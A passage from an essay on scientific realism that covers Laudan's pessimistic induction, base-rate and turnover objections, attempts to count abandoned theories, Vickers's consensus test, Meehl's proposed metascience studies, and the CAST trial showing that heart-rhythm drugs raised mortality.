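- the electromagnetic ether, a medium thought to carry electric and magnetic effects
- the optical ether, a medium thought to carry light
- circular inertia, the idea that a body left to itself keeps moving in a circle
- spontaneous generation, the idea that living things arise from lifeless matter

Laudan reasoned that a theory can't be even approximately true if nothing like its central objects exists. He also suggested that for every highly successful past theory whose objects we still believe in, one could find half a dozen whose objects we don't.

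Laudan called a theory successful if it had worked well, meaning that it had made predictions that came true and had explained many different things. He kept the standard loose on purpose, because under a strict one much of science would count as unsuccessful and realists would have little success to explain. The loose standard also makes his list more relevant to satisfying explanations, since explaining many things is an explanatory virtue. Realists often reply that a theory should count as successful only if it correctly predicted something new. That standard removes the theory of humors from the list fairly easily, but realists who adopt it concede that explaining a great deal doesn't show that a theory is true.

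Augustin Fresnel's theory that light consists of waves in the optical ether meets the tighter standard. In 1818 Siméon Denis Poisson, who didn't believe the theory, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc. He thought this was absurd, but François Arago tried the experiment and found the spot. Laudan considered this as clear a case of empirical success as any.

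Laudan also gave examples of the opposite kind, theories about real things that did badly for a long time. One was William Prout's idea that the atoms of heavier elements are built from hydrogen atoms. It had something right, but measurements seemed to refute it for most of the nineteenth century. Chlorine atoms, for example, seemed to weigh about 35.5 times as much as hydrogen atoms, which is not a whole number, and nobody yet knew that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of lighter and heavier atoms. Laudan thought ether theories in the same period were more successful than atomic ones. If he was right, a scientist in 1840 who trusted whichever worked better would have chosen the wrong one. This comes closer to the comparative claim than the list does, but it is one comparison in one period.

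### The argument as an induction

Many philosophers read Laudan as arguing that if six out of seven successful past theories turned out to be false, then about six out of seven of today's successful theories will too.

The trouble is that nobody counted. Laudan introduced his ratio with the words "I daresay", and he chose the twelve theories because they were successful and false, so they can't give a rate any more than the case histories could. The encyclopedia adds that the list contains nothing from the twentieth century, and that it is unclear what should count as one theory. (Moti Mizrahi has since drawn random samples of theories, and Ludwig Fahrbach has argued that most scientific work is too recent for the list to represent.)

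The generalization also leaves out the evidence for particular theories. Doctors have far better evidence that bacteria cause cholera than their predecessors had for blaming an imbalance of humors, and the share of all past theories that were overturned does not reflect that difference.

If present theories are unreliable, it is also unclear how anyone could know that the old ones were false. Mary Hesse answered in 1976 that successive theories contradict each other about what the world is made of, so they can't all be true. She concluded that if we have no right to favor our own, we must say that they are all false. Her first step is sound, but her conclusion is too strong, because someone who favors none of five conflicting theories should give each a chance of at most 20%, which is low but not zero.

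### The argument as a refutation

The other reading needs no prediction about present theories. It takes the realist's claim that success is a sign of truth and tries to derive a contradiction from it, a form of argument called a reductio. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, sets out the steps, following a reconstruction by Peter Lewis:

1. Suppose that success is a reliable test of truth.
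2. Then most of today's successful theories are true.
3. Most past theories must then be false, because they differ significantly from today's.
4. But many of those past theories were successful.
5. So success isn't a reliable test of truth after all.

Realists have mostly attacked the third step. In the 1990s Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos argued that a theory can be partly true, and that the parts responsible for its successes usually survive in its successors. Peter Vickers later proposed a way to identify parts that weren't needed for a success. If a weaker claim that follows from an assumption is enough to derive a prediction, the prediction doesn't support the rest of the assumption. Laplace's correction to the speed of sound, for example, didn't depend on heat being a fluid.

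Kyle Stanford, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, objected in 2006 that this defense can hardly fail. Realists use present theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its successes, so the two are bound to match. Psillos replied that scientists can often identify the parts responsible for a theory's success without knowing what will replace it. Einstein, for instance, took it for granted, without needing general relativity, that Newton's law accounted for most of Mercury's drift.

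Psillos has a point about Newton, but even if this defense works, it does little to support satisfying explanations. In Laplace's case, it keeps a modest claim about compressed air but gives up the fluid that had made heat seem intelligible.

Lewis himself argued in 2001 that the last step commits the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a test by its results without considering how common the thing tested for is. Suppose that every true theory succeeds and only 5% of false ones do, which would make success an excellent test of truth. Suppose also that scientists in some past period came up with 121 theories, of which one was true. The true theory succeeds, and so do 6 of the 120 false ones. False theories then outnumber true ones by six to one among the successful theories, which is Laudan's ratio, even though the test is excellent, because so few of the theories were true to begin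 with.

Lewis thought that the present differs from the past because most current theories are successful. With the same test, at most about 5 of every 100 theories could be both successful and false. So if 60 of 100 current theories are successful, at least about 55 of those 60 should be true.

Saatsi objects that nobody can say which theories belong among the 114 false failures. They might be only those proposed by eminent scientists, or every idea published in a journal, and the test's supposed reliability depends on the choice. Saatsi also finds it unbelievable that most current theories are successful in the demanding sense that realists need, and suggests that anyone who believes this look through the *Journal of Mathematical Physics*.

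Lewis's arithmetic is right, but it defends only a comparative link between success and truth. In his example, a successful theory is far more likely to be true than an unsuccessful one, but most successful theories are still false. Laudan said he was arguing against the claim that a successful theory is *probably* approximately true. That claim is false in a period like the one in the example, and anyone who believed a theory then because it worked so well would usually have been wrong.

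K. Brad Wray reads Laudan's argument even more simply, as a search for counterexamples. One successful but false theory does refute the claim that all successful theories are true, but the encyclopedia notes that the rest of the history is then unnecessary. Mizrahi replies that realists never meant "all" and that their claim allows exceptions, just as "birds fly" is true even though kiwis don't.

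### The same charge against the no-miracles argument

In 2000, Colin Howson had already raised the same objection to the realists' own argument. According to *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* (Dyck, 2023), realists argue that a successful theory is probably true because a true theory would very probably succeed and a false one very probably wouldn't. This doesn't follow. If 95% of true theories and 5% of false ones succeed, but only 1 theory in 1,000 is true, a successful theory has a 1.9% chance of being true.

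Psillos answered that scientists who suspect that true theories are rare will be cautious about accepting one, which should reduce the number of false theories that succeed. Dyck replied that caution may not be enough. If only 1 in 1,000 theories were true, and every true theory but only 1% of false ones succeeded, success would raise a theory's chance of being true only to about 9%.

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann found a better answer in 2018. They agreed that the success of a single theory proves little, but pointed out that realists can also ask how often theories in a field succeed. Write k for the highest chance of success that a false theory could have. Then:

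P(T) ≥ P(S) − k

Suppose that 30 of every 100 theories tested in some field succeed, and that 5% of the false theories succeed. At most about 5 of the 30 successful theories can be false, so at least 25 are approximately true. A successful theory in that field therefore has at least an 83% chance of being approximately true. This calculation doesn't assume what share of all the tested theories are true. In general, the chance is above half whenever the overall success rate is more than twice the success rate of false theories.

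The success rate has to cover every theory scientists tested. Dyck warns against using only the theories we now call our best, since we call them that because they succeeded. Scientists also throw out hopeless ideas before testing them, so the false theories they do test are better than average and more likely to succeed. If k were 20% in the example, the guarantee would fall from 83% to 33%.

In 2020, Florian Boge objected to Dawid and Hartmann, questioning whether the success of other theories in a field is evidence for a new one. If some weather forecasters in ancient Greece had done fairly well, that would be little reason to trust a new forecaster we knew nothing else about. Physicists also considered many alternatives to general relativity, and on Dawid and Hartmann's reasoning, the earlier successes of physics should have led people to expect those alternatives to succeed too.

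Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, replies that this is how estimates from a record normally work. If all we know about a theory is its field, the field's success rate is the natural starting point, and anyone who knows something more specific about the theory should use it. A reasonable expectation can also turn out wrong. If the new theories kept failing, people should lower their estimate for the next one.

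Boge's second objection is more damaging to realists. Suppose that the theories in a field fall into ten equally large camps, and that theories in different camps contradict each other. Only one camp can contain true theories, so at most 10% of the theories are true. But if 30% of them succeed and k is 5%, Dawid and Hartmann's formula implies that at least 25% are true. Nyström accepts that these figures can't all be right, but rejects the 5%. If theories that contradict each other keep succeeding, false theories must succeed more often than realists assume.

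This seems right, and it brings the dispute back to Laudan. Dawid and Hartmann showed that the no-miracles argument can be valid, but they didn't try to show that false theories rarely succeed, the premise that Laudan's examples call into question. Neither side can settle by logic how often false theories succeed.

### Counting theories and counting dates

Marc Lange raised a different objection in 2002. Suppose that science has ten fields, each with one accepted theory at a time. Nine fields found a true theory at the start and kept it. The tenth has gone through twenty theories, all false. Scientists have then held 29 theories in total, of which 20 (69%) are false, even though nine of the ten theories they held at any date were true.

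If the tenth field had gone through 54 theories, the false ones would outnumber the true ones by six to one. Laudan's ratio could therefore be right even if 90% of accepted theories were true at every moment in history. Lange called overlooking this the turnover fallacy. He argued that concluding that most present theories are false requires knowing that, at most past dates, most of the theories then accepted were false. That is harder to show than that most theories ever accepted were false, because one unstable field can supply many failures.

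Saatsi replies that this objection doesn't apply to the reductio, because the reductio doesn't predict which theories scientists will replace. Twenty successful false theories count against the link between success and truth even if they all come from one field. Saatsi adds that if we know only that a theory is successful, we have to treat it as a random pick from all successful theories, most of which are false.

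But we usually know more than that. Someone in Lange's imaginary world could see that one field keeps replacing its theories and the other nine don't, and would be wrong to trust all ten equally. Samuel Ruhmkorff's *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* therefore applies the argument to medicine alone. Saatsi answers that a theory might last for reasons other than being true, and realists would have to show that lasting success is a sign of truth. This demand is reasonable, since the humoral theory lasted for most of two thousand years despite being false.

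### Explanations nobody had thought of

People often defend a satisfying explanation by saying that it is the only one that makes sense. Lavoisier wrote in 1789 that it was difficult to understand the effects of heat without supposing that they came from "a real and material substance". Presumably he couldn't think of a good alternative.

Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the truth is among the possibilities they considered. Stanford's main argument, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), is that it repeatedly wasn't, because scientists failed to conceive of the theories that later won, even though the evidence they already had supported those theories about as well as the ones they accepted. He concluded that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too.

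Stanford's main examples come from theories of heredity. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the corresponding parts of the offspring. On this account a child has its mother's nose because her nose sent out particles. Stanford argues that Darwin never conceived of the possibility that mother and child have similar noses because both grew from the same inherited material. August Weismann did conceive of it, but he thought an embryo divides up its hereditary material as it grows, so that a muscle cell ends up with only what it needs to be muscle. It apparently didn't occur to him that cells might keep the whole set and use different parts of it, as nearly all of them do.

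The effect on a probability can be large. Suppose that researchers have thought of three explanations and give each a 20% chance, leaving 40% for something nobody has thought of. An experiment then rules out two of the three. If the unknown explanations, taken together, predicted the result as well as the survivor did, the survivor's chance rises from 20% to 33%. Researchers who forget about the unknown explanations will think it has risen to 100%, because nothing else on their list is left. (The figures are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the 40%.)

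This argument fits satisfying explanations better than Laudan's does. The sense of understanding can make people stop looking for alternatives, as Trout warned, and then they won't find any. But Stanford aimed the argument at theories whose support comes mainly from ruling out rivals, especially theories about things far removed from everyday experience, so it has little force against the claim that the heart pumps blood.

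The encyclopedia objects that the argument needs support from the older one. If new theories keep the important parts of the theories they replace, the unconceived alternatives may be close relatives of what we already believe, and missing them would matter less. One could also reply that thousands of competing researchers will miss fewer alternatives than Darwin or Weismann did. Stanford has responded that modern science may explore fewer unusual ideas, since researchers now depend on grants and peer review, which tend to favor safe projects.

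Greg Frost-Arnold argued in 2019 that past scientists sometimes accepted false theories for another reason: their evidence was misleading, meaning that it favored the wrong theory. Astronomers in 1600, for example, already had Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. But if it did, the nearer stars should have appeared to shift during the year, and nobody could detect a shift. The stars were much farther away than most people thought, and the shift was too small to measure until 1838. Thinking of more theories wouldn't have helped much. If evidence has often misled careful people in this way, ours may be misleading us now, even if we have considered every rival theory.

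### Whether present scientists are in the same position

All these arguments assume that we are similar enough to past scientists that their failures count against us. In *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, Roush denies that anyone has shown this.

Roush grants that scientists should be well calibrated. If they learned that their methods lead to true theories half the time, they should be only 50% confident in a typical theory. But a track record is evidence about someone's reliability only if they are still doing the same thing, and scientists have changed their methods. They now use control groups, random assignment, statistical methods and computers, which catch mistakes that earlier methods missed. On this view, one method is more reliable than another if it catches all the errors the other catches and some that the other misses.

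This is a good answer to anyone who would apply the failure rate of 1700 to the present, but it shows only that we do better than our predecessors. If the share of new theories that are true rose from 5% to 20%, science would have improved greatly, but most new theories would still be false. Roush acknowledges that a better method may add nothing on a particular topic, and that scientists may not use it well. The improvements also help some claims more than others. A control group can show that a drug works but may reveal little about why, and random assignment can't produce an explanation that nobody has thought of.

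Wray gave a reason to expect theories to be abandoned even if scientists' methods are excellent. Any theory represents only the features of the world that mattered for the questions scientists were asking when they developed it. Their interests change, and eventually they replace the theory with one better suited to their new questions. Wray therefore expects scientists to discard many of today's theories too, but he doesn't think a discarded theory was necessarily a failure. If he is right, the share of theories scientists abandon will overstate the share they overturn, since they can drop a theory without finding that its central claims were false.

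Without a count, we can't use the pessimistic induction to estimate the chance that a present theory is wrong. Laudan's six-to-one ratio fits a history in which nearly every theory was false at every date, but it also fits Lange's, in which nine out of ten were true. The cases do show that a theory can explain a great deal and work well but still be false. They also show that "nothing else makes sense" is a poor argument by itself, because capable scientists said it about caloric and the ether when they lacked the right alternative or the right evidence.

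## Attempts to count how many theories were abandoned

Laudan's ratio of six failures to every success was a guess, and the philosopher Moti Mizrahi tried to replace it with a count. The blog post *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015) quotes the method he used in 2013. He searched for the word "theory" in Oxford's dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics and its companion to the history of modern science. He collected 124 uses, picked 40 at random and sorted them by whether scientists still accept the theory. Scientists had abandoned 6 of the 40 (15%). Including the theories they were still debating raised the share to 27%.

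Wray called this work preliminary and asked for more. Mizrahi replied in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* (2016). He searched three of the Oxford works for "theory", "entity" and "posit" (something a theory assumes to exist), and again drew 40 entries at random, this time from 1,046 results. Scientists accept 32 of the 40, debate 5 and have abandoned 3 (7.5%).

Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for 3 in 40, a range that allows for chance in sampling, is wide, from about 3% to 20%. But even if all the debated theories in the first sample count as failures, making 11 in 40, the upper limit is about 43%. It is therefore unlikely that most entries in these books are failures and the sample missed this by chance.

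Sorting the entries took judgment, and some of Mizrahi's choices are odd. His three abandoned entries are the ether, absolute space and epigenesis, the idea that an embryo forms its parts gradually instead of starting out with all of them in miniature. Biologists still accept epigenesis in that broad sense. His debated entries include jumping genes, pieces of DNA that move around the genome, for which Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983. Both choices made science look slightly worse. Because only three entries were abandoned, counting epigenesis as accepted would cut the abandoned share by a third, from 7.5% to 5%.

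### What the reference books leave out

A bigger problem is that most of these books are current dictionaries, and a dictionary of physics is meant to explain the physics in use now, so it probably leaves out many failed theories. Mizrahi points out that the dictionaries include discarded ideas such as caloric and phlogiston. But for the count to be fair, they would have to cover failed theories about as thoroughly as successful ones.

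Suppose that scientists have accepted 1,000 theories over the centuries and overturned 600 of them. A dictionary has entries on 90% of the 400 survivors and 10% of the 600 failures, which makes 360 survivors and 60 failures. A random sample of its entries would suggest that about 14% of theories fail, close to what Mizrahi found in 2013, when the true figure is 60%. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many failed theories the Oxford dictionaries omit.)

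The blog post suggests checking whether the percentages change if one counts only the theories in the companion to the history of science, or in other histories. That would help, but historians also choose what to write about, and they are more likely to cover a famous mistake than a dull one. An old textbook would be a better source, because its authors didn't know which of the theories in it would fail.

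Most of the 32 accepted entries in the second sample are things, processes or classes of molecule, such as the electron, the ion, the enzyme, oxidation and the polar lipid, rather than explanations. Scientists can reject an explanation of something without rejecting the thing itself. "Atom" is on the accepted list, for example, although Thomson's explanation of atoms as knotted vortices failed.

Wray similarly objects that a word can stay in use while its meaning changes. Ptolemy's followers called a star a planet if it wandered across the sky, while Copernicus used the word for a body that orbits the Sun. Mizrahi answers that many philosophers no longer think a word's reference depends on how people describe the thing, so two people can talk about the same object while holding very different theories of it. This is a reasonable defense of the claim that scientists were right that atoms exist,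 but it doesn't help determine how often their explanations were right.

The 2013 sample is better in this respect, since its items are at least called theories. The blog post questions how many of them are fundamental enough for the debate over scientific realism. Its author didn't recognize one of them, RRKM theory, which chemists use to calculate how fast molecules react. Whether the theories are fundamental matters less here, because an explanation doesn't have to be fundamental to be satisfying. The post also observes that something that happens 15% or 27% of the time doesn't feel like a miracle. Mizrahi's figures therefore don't help someone who says it would take a miracle for a successful theory to be false, although they fit the weaker realist claim that most such theories are true.

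Mizrahi's other evidence is weaker. He searched journal articles published since the early 1980s for "posit", "posited" and "positing". He found 32 current posits, such as ribosomes and natural selection, in fifty random results from the life sciences, and 42 in fifty from physics. He compares these totals with the 12 theories on Laudan's list, but the lengths of two lists drawn from different sources don't give a failure rate. Recent articles are also unlikely to posit theories that had already been abandoned, such as phlogiston. And Mizrahi counts the multiverse as a current posit in the physics list, though he lists it as debated in his other sample.

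He also shows that some ideas last. Scientists have written about oxygen for more than two centuries, whereas by his dates phlogiston lasted from about 1703 to 1780 and caloric from about 1783 to 1850. Since 1995, more than half of each year's physics publications in the digital library JSTOR have contained the word "field". But a pessimist can accept all of this, because even if six out of seven successful theories failed, the seventh could still dominate its subject for centuries.

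### A failure rate per decade

Even a complete list of theories would understate how often theories are abandoned if many of them were new. Scientists build a theory to fit the data they have, so there has been little time to collect data that contradict a recent one. Medical researchers have the same problem in survival studies, because some patients joined only recently. They solve it by following each patient from a fixed starting point and counting how long each one was at risk.

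The same method works for theories. Someone would start the clock when scientists accepted a theory and stop it when they overturned it, or at the end of the study if they hadn't. Here are five invented theories, followed until 2020:

| Theory | Accepted | Overturned | Decades at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1900 | 1930 | 3 |
| B | 1940 | Still accepted | 8 |
| C | 1960 | 2000 | 4 |
| D | 1990 | Still accepted | 3 |
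| E | 2000 | Still accepted | 2 |

Two of the five theories, or 40%, failed. But they were at risk of being overturned for a combined 20 decades, so the failure rate is 2 in 20, or 10% per decade. If that rate stayed constant, a newly accepted theory would have a 35% chance of lasting a century (0.9 to the power of 10) and a 65% chance of being overturned. An actual study would need far more than five theories.

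A single average can combine theories about subjects as different as digestion and earthquakes. The psychologist Paul Meehl defended this kind of pooling in *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992) by comparing it to life insurance. Insurers count all deaths together, whether customers die of heart disease or in car accidents, but they also sort customers by age, weight, occupation and other traits. Someone counting theories could likewise sort them by field or by how satisfying they were.

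The rate may not be constant, though. Perhaps most bad theories fail early and the rest are fairly safe. If the failure rate were 10% per decade for the first two decades and 2% after that, 69% of theories would last a century, compared with 35% at a constant 10%. Theories may also fail more often as they age. Poynard and colleagues estimated that 15% of the conclusions in liver research became false or obsolete in their first 20 years, and 39% of the rest did so in the next 20. Assuming a constant rate based on the first 20 years would have greatly underestimated the later failures.

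### The growth of science

The number of recent theories matters a great deal because science has grown so fast. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach, whom Mizrahi quotes, estimated in 2011 that half of all scientific work had been done in the previous 15 to 20 years, and three quarters in the previous 30 to 40. If the total doubles every 20 years, only 1/32 of it, or about 3%, is more than a century old.

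Fahrbach used this against Laudan. Every theory on Laudan's list was abandoned more than a hundred years ago, in the period that Fahrbach estimates produced the first 5% of all scientific work. On this view, judging science as a whole by its eighteenth- and nineteenth-century failures is like polling only the oldest 5% of a population, because most science is modern.

Wray replied in 2013 that earlier scientists could have made the same argument. When something doubles every 20 years, half of it is always less than 20 years old. A physicist in 1890 could have pointed out that most scientific work was recent, that none of it had overturned Newton's mechanics, and that the theories overturned in earlier centuries dated from a time when few people did science. Fifteen years later, Einstein published special relativity. Wray concluded that Fahrbach hadn't found a difference between present and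 past theories that would make the present ones less likely to be overturned.

Wray's reply works against arguments that rely only on growth in the number of theories. But Fahrbach could still be right that theories now fail less often than they used to, and calculating the failure rate separately for each period would show whether they do. Growth makes a simple count understate how often theories fail. Suppose that scientists accepted 100 theories in 1900 and 900 in 2000, and that 10% of the surviving theories in each group are overturned every decade. By 2020, 72 of the older theories and 171 of the newer ones will have been overturned. That is 24% of all 1,000 theories, even though each theory has a 65% chance of being overturned within a century.

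A decade may also be the wrong unit for measuring how often theories fail. If scientists now do many times more work in ten years than their predecessors did in 1850, a theory that lasts from 2010 to 2020 may have survived more attempts to refute it than one that lasted from 1850 to 1900. Counting failures per thousand papers would allow for this, but only if the papers test the theory. Most physicists who write "field" in an article are presumably using the idea rather than testing it.

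### Claims that nearly all scientists call facts

Peter Vickers's list of false but successful theories is longer than Laudan's, but he thinks some scientific claims will never be overturned. He proposed a way to identify them without judging the evidence. He considers a claim safe if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it without hedging and call it an established fact, provided that they form a large, international community with diverse perspectives. Claims that don't meet this standard may also be safe.

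In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?* (2023), a reply to three reviewers of his book on the subject, Vickers repeats that no claim meeting these conditions has ever turned out false, "despite enormous opportunity for that to happen". It isn't clear how many claims this covers, but his book lists 30 examples. He didn't choose them at random, and even if he had, the failure rate could still be nearly 10%, since at that rate all 30 would hold up about 4% of the time.

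Nineteenth-century physics looks like a counterexample to Vickers's claim, since nearly all physicists then accepted classical mechanics. Vickers replies that they weren't diverse enough to meet his standard, because they were a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He says he can set the standard this high because he claims only that whatever meets it is safe. That is true, but a higher standard leaves fewer past cases that could have refuted him. Hardly any scientific community before the late twentieth century would qualify, so most of the claims that meet the standard have had only a few decades in which they could have been overturned.

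One of the reviewers, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, asked whether the test is circular. To know whether a community is diverse enough for its agreement to be trustworthy, we would have to check whether the claims it agreed on were true, which is what the test was supposed to establish. Vickers replies that we can sometimes check the claims independently. For example, GPS satellites can track the movement of continents, so we don't need to measure the diversity of geologists to know that continents move. Cases like this can show how much diversity is enough, and we can then apply that standard where we have no such check.

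This answers the charge of strict circularity, but knowing how a theory turned out may still influence how diverse someone judges its supporters to have been. The same risk applies to the 95% threshold, because nobody surveyed physicists in 1890 and we can only guess whether 94% or 96% of them would have called a claim an established fact.

Another reviewer, David Harker, imagined a slightly different history in which the geologists who rejected continental drift were diverse enough to pass Vickers's test, so "continents do not drift" would have counted as a fact. Vickers replies that this didn't happen, and that a more diverse community might have been more cautious. He supports the second point with research suggesting that men are more overconfident than women, including a study of share traders, whose work is very different from geology.

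In *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science?*, Mario Alai asks why agreement should be a sign of truth. If scientists could reach 95% agreement by following one another, the lack of reversals so far would be little reason to expect none in the future. Vickers argues that science rewards people who find mistakes, so if there were room for doubt, more than 5% would be doubting. But according to Alai, Vickers grants that scientists may also follow the crowd, and he ultimately relies on the historical record.

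Alai offers successful predictions as the missing reason. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within one degree of where a calculation from Newton's theory had put it. A random guess would come that close 2 times in 360, or 1 in 180, so Alai infers that the parts of the theory needed for the prediction had a 1 in 180 chance of being false. This is the base-rate fallacy again, because 1 in 180 is only the chance that a false theory would get the position right by luck. Alai also suggests, more modestly, that near-unanimous agreement shows that a claim is at least partly true.

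The claims in Vickers's record are closer to findings than to explanations, which limits what can be learned from it about satisfying explanations. They include "smoking causes cancer" and "human beings evolved from apes that lived on Earth several million years ago". Vickers says that careful wording can make such statements survive any feasible discovery, and that scientists could change their minds about exactly how smoking causes cancer without doubting that it does. These claims last partly because they leave out the mechanism, which is often what makes an explanation satisfying.

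Vickers is trying to set up an institute to survey scientists on particular statements. If it also asked them to rate how satisfying they found the explanations behind those statements, it would collect the kind of ratings that are missing for past theories.

### How often the consensus wrongly rejected an idea

Scientists can also agree to reject an idea that turns out to be right. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), checked the first ten entries on a popular list of scientists supposedly ridiculed by their colleagues and later vindicated, and found that two fit the description. Astronomers ignored Hannes Alfvén's work on electrically charged gas in space for about thirty years, and geologists spent decades scorning J Harlen Bretz, who had worked out that an enormous flood carved the landscape of eastern Washington state. He gave half a point each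 to Ernst Chladni, who argued that meteorites were real, and Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, whose work on collapsing stars Arthur Eddington attacked.

The other six didn't fit. Svante Arrhenius's examiners were skeptical of his thesis on charged atoms in solution, but he sent it to leading chemists, and one of them traveled to Sweden to recruit him. Watson and Crick were included even though, according to the list itself, nobody had ridiculed them. Alexander found that recognition usually came within about ten years and very rarely took as long as thirty.

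This was one person's quick check, partly from short online biographies, and the list's author disputed it. The list left out rejected ideas that were wrong, so the check can't show what share of rejected ideas were right. It does suggest that people exaggerate how long scientists resisted good ideas, which is one more reason to distrust a count based on well-known stories.

### Scoring theories and following them

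*Using Meta-Scientific Studies to Clarify or Resolve Questions* (Faust and Meehl, 2002) proposed a study that would come much closer to testing the comparative claim. David Faust and Meehl, both clinical psychologists, thought that philosophers of science, like many therapists, had a bad habit of arguing from memorable cases. The history of science contains so many episodes that some can be found to support almost any claim. Among tens of thousands of episodes, even a method that works 1% of the time would have hundreds of successes.

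Their plan has four main steps:

1. Draw a random sample of past theories.
2. Score each one on features that people think make a theory good, such as simplicity, breadth, rigor, elegance and the precision of its predictions.
3. Record whether it survived.
4. Use statistics to find out which features, in which combination, predicted survival.

Faust and Meehl preferred to start with what they called mini-theories, such as an account of how one part of digestion works, rather than with the theories of Newton, Darwin and Einstein. A single field may have hundreds or thousands of mini-theories, which would provide enough cases to tell a feature that helps slightly from one that doesn't help at all.

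Meehl had worked out many of the details ten years earlier. To be safe, he would count a theory as a survivor only if textbooks had presented it as fact for at least fifty years. He wanted to score each theory well before its outcome was clear. If scientists ran 100 experiments on a theory before they gave it up, he would score it as it stood after the first 50, a point he called its experimental half-life.

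He also suggested a formula for scoring a theory's predictions:

C = (1 − I/S) × (1 − D/S)

Here S is the width of the range of results that seemed possible beforehand, I is the width of the range the theory allows, and D is how far the result fell outside the theory's range. Suppose a substance's melting point could plausibly fall anywhere in a 200-degree range. A theory that allows a 100-degree range scores 0.5 if the result falls inside it. A theory that allows only a 2-degree range and misses by 10 degrees scores 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.94. Meehl thought this matched how scientists judge theories, since they are more impressed by a near miss from a precise theory than by a hit from a vague one.

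He treated the formula as a guess to be tested. He wrote that he would abandon it if a dozen theories from different sciences showed almost no relation between this score and survival.

The study would show whether explanatory virtues such as simplicity, breadth and elegance, which make explanations attractive, also help them last. Meehl also wanted to compare the scores with what scientists said about each theory at the time. This could show whether their overall impression of a theory predicted its survival better than a formula combining a few simple measurements.

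Faust and Meehl had a reason to suspect that it wasn't. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors looked at biopsy slides from terminally ill patients, rated several features of each slide, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had no relation to how long the patients lived. But some of the feature ratings did, and a statistical combination of those predicted survival modestly well. The doctors had noticed useful features but combined them badly. Someone who finds a theory satisfying may be doing something similar, though judging a theory is a very different task from reading a slide.

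The main difficulty is deciding what survival means. A theory may stay in textbooks because it is easy to teach, or because nobody has tested it. Meehl accepted that a few of the survivors would later turn out to be false, but argued that this wouldn't ruin the study. Psychologists routinely check a new test against a measure they know is imperfect, and over the years they often come to trust the test more than the measure. But this works best when the errors are random. If scientists keep theories longer because they are satisfying, as Trout's argument implies, satisfaction would predict survival even if it had nothing to do with truth. Checking the survivors against later evidence, not just textbooks, would reduce this problem.

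Researchers have mostly proposed methods for counting abandoned theories rather than used them. Meehl wrote in 1992 that there was "almost no empirical data to go on", and ten years later Faust and Meehl said that researchers hadn't yet applied these methods to scientists' higher-level judgments. They credited the historian Frank Sulloway with showing that one could build the necessary databases. But according to Meehl, Sulloway used data such as scientists' age, religion and birth order to predict statistically which of them would accept a correct theory early, not which theories would last.

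None of the counts described here measured how satisfying people found the theories, so they can't show whether satisfying theories are more often wrong. Mini-theories would suit a test of this well, because hindsight would rarely bias the results. Very few people know, for example, which of two explanations of some detail of digestion won a century ago. Researchers could describe both in plain language, ask people outside the field how satisfying they found each one, and then look up which survived.

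## Medical explanations tested by trials

Doctors often adopt a treatment because its mechanism makes sense, and researchers test it only later. The test is usually a randomized trial, which assigns patients by chance to the treatment or an alternative and compares their outcomes. A trial can give an answer within a few years, and researchers have published thousands, so we can count failures instead of guessing at them as Laudan did.

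### Extra heartbeats and sudden death

In the late 1960s, hospitals began to monitor patients' heartbeats continuously. Many heart attack survivors had extra beats that began in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Doctors suspected that these beats could lead to a fatal rhythm. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, doctors treated the beats for two decades without empirical evidence that this helped.

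Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, set out the reasoning, which comes to four steps:

1. The patient swallows a drug, and the blood carries it to the heart.
2. The drug changes the electrical behavior of the heart's cells.
3. This change suppresses the extra beats.
4. With fewer extra beats, the patient is less likely to die suddenly.

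Patients with extra heartbeats did die more often than patients without them, and the drugs did suppress the extra beats. But as Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* explains, the early trials had measured only the drugs' effects on heart rhythm. When reviewers first combined the results of the trials in 1983, they found no evidence that the drugs reduced deaths.

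The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested the fourth step. Its investigators recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. They first tried each patient on one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people and, for 1,727 of them, had found a drug that suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug that had worked for them or to a placebo. The first three steps had therefore succeeded in everyone in the main trial.

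The investigators had planned for a benefit. They wanted 4,400 patients, enough to detect a 30% fall in sudden deaths, and they chose a one-sided statistical test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. Instead they had to stop encainide and flecainide early. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the total deaths after an average of ten months as 63 on the two drugs and 26 on placebo:

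| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The investigators didn't know why the drugs had killed people. The usual explanation now is that both drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In muscle that is short of blood, a slow signal can circle back into cells that have already recovered from the last beat, and start a fast rhythm that keeps itself going. This fits the patients in the trial. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, point out that most had joined within 30 days of their heart attack and that more than a third had had no treatment to restore blood flow. (It is also a satisfying explanation that people found after they knew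 the result.)

*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1990) notes that the drug companies' earlier records on encainide and flecainide covered more than 3,000 patients and gave no indication of the danger. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether a death was caused by a heart drug or by heart disease.

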